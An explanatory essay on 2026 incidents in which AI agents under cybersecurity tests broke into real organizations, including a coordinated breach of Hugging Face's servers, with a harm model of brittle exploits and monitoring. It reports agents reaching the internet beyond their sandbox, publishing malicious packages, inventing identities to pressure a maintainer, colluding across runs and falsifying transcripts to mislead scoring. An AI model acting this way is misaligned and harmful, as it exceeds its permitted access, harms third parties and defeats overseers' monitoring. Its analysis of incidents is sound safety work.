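
In July and August 2026, Anthropic, the UK's AISI and OpenAI each reported that AI agents had attacked real people or systems during tests of their hacking ability. All three had turned off some of the safeguards that normally restrict hacking.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The models' task was to attack fictional companies. They were told they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

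Two of the three break-ins began when a model couldn't reach its intended target. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one, took credentials, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Even with that very low success rate, the model still broke into a real company's systems.

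The other model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package for its fictional target to install. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company unknown to the model. The model obtained credentials from that system and used them to get further into the company's network.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, but the organizations would have suffered the same harm either way.

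AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

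AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, so $h$ was small here. It was not zero, because GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI also warns that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant, and that they came close to succeeding.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did much more damage. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit software flaws. The agents weren't supposed to have access to the internet or contact with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reports that agents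 ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets, but the company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the credentials. In its later timeline, Hugging Face adds that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking challenges, stored in five datasets.

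The attack was apparently pointless as a way to get a higher score. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret answers their tasks asked for. But they believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have submitted the answers without the attack. An attempt can therefore seriously harm someone else even if the optimizer gains nothing.

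The agents' caution seems to have limited the damage. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira noticed that whenever an agent sent the cloud system a destructive command, it asked the system only to simulate the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A less careful agent with the same success rate could have done far more harm.

### How often an optimizer tries again

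Unreliability can increase or reduce the number of attempts. If the optimizer keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average, and the expected total harm is

$$H + \frac{1-p}{p}\,h$$

With the earlier values of $H$ and $h$, this is 149 for the exploit that works 1% of the time and 52 for the one that works 30% of the time. The brittle exploit does nearly three times as much harm because it fails an average of 99 times before it succeeds. If the optimizer stops after five attempts, the brittle exploit does less harm, about 7 units compared with 44. It does more harm than the other exploit if the optimizer is allowed more than 43 attempts.

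Attempts by software often take few resources, so a limit of 43 is easy to exceed. According to OpenAI, its agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the collection but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more than 40 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task there as one that some model had solved. They were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. In these tests, the failure of the intended solution led agents to make more attempts outside the domain.

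How persistent an agent is depends partly on its design, though. The internal model behind most of the attack had been trained to be persistent. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that giving agents the instructions and software of its public products could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. Persistence also depends on how much each attempt reduces the optimizer's reward. If an attempt lowers the reward by 0.2 and success adds 10, an exploit that works 1% of the time isn't worth trying even once.

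The formula also treats attempts as independent, but an optimizer can learn from failures. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure raises the chance by one percentage point. The first success then takes about 12 attempts on average instead of 100. An optimizer that gives up after 20 attempts succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 18% if it learns nothing. Giving up early therefore provides much less protection when the optimizer learns this quickly.

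The agents in these incidents passed on what they had learned. One agent in AISI's tests left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. METR reports that some of OpenAI's agents risked their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. One agent's failure could therefore improve the chances of the rest.

### Whether failures give enough warning

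Defenders can also learn from failures. An exploit that fails 99 times before it works gives them 99 chances to notice it, which is the best reason to think that brittleness protects people even when failures do some harm.

Suppose people notice a failed attempt and stop the optimizer for good with probability $w$. If it otherwise continues until it succeeds, its chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,w}$$

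When people catch one failure in ten, the brittle exploit, which works 1% of the time, has only a 9% chance of ever succeeding. Its expected total harm is about 14 units, compared with 42 for the more reliable exploit. When people catch only one failure in a thousand, the brittle exploit has a 91% chance of eventually succeeding, and its expected total harm is 136 units, compared with 52 for the reliable one. The two are equally harmful when people catch one failure in fifty. So brittleness reduces harm if people are reasonably attentive, but increases it if they are not and the optimizer is persistent.

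Some of the failures brought a quick response. People noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded machines, and programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed its code and distributed fixes. A worm that copied itself less often might have gone unnoticed for longer. The public registry's security systems removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of an alert about unusual data transfers.

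But that alert came on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only in late July, when it went looking after OpenAI's announcement, and the earliest it found dated from April. The two affected organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

OpenAI had more warning than anyone else. On 8 May, an agent that needed the internet to complete its task tried to get access and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and an internal team saw some of this activity. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of an internal server made it unavailable. OpenAI took the server offline the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company blocked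 the routes they had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different flaw. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI noticed several failures, but $w$ in the formula counts only responses that stop the optimizer. Blocking one route would stop an exploit but not the optimizer, because the agents were searching for any route that worked. The people who saw the early signs also weren't always able to act on them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know how significant the communication between agents was.

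Many failures can make each one harder to interpret. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, most of which led nowhere, and found that the failures had hidden the successful path. An agent may also conceal its attempts. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found that agents had falsified small parts to mislead the scoring program. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs its monitors use, and it found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

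People also get fewer warnings as exploits become more reliable. If they catch one in fifty failed attempts, they have a two-in-three chance of stopping an exploit before its first success when it works 1% of the time, but less than a 5% chance when it works 30% of the time. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.
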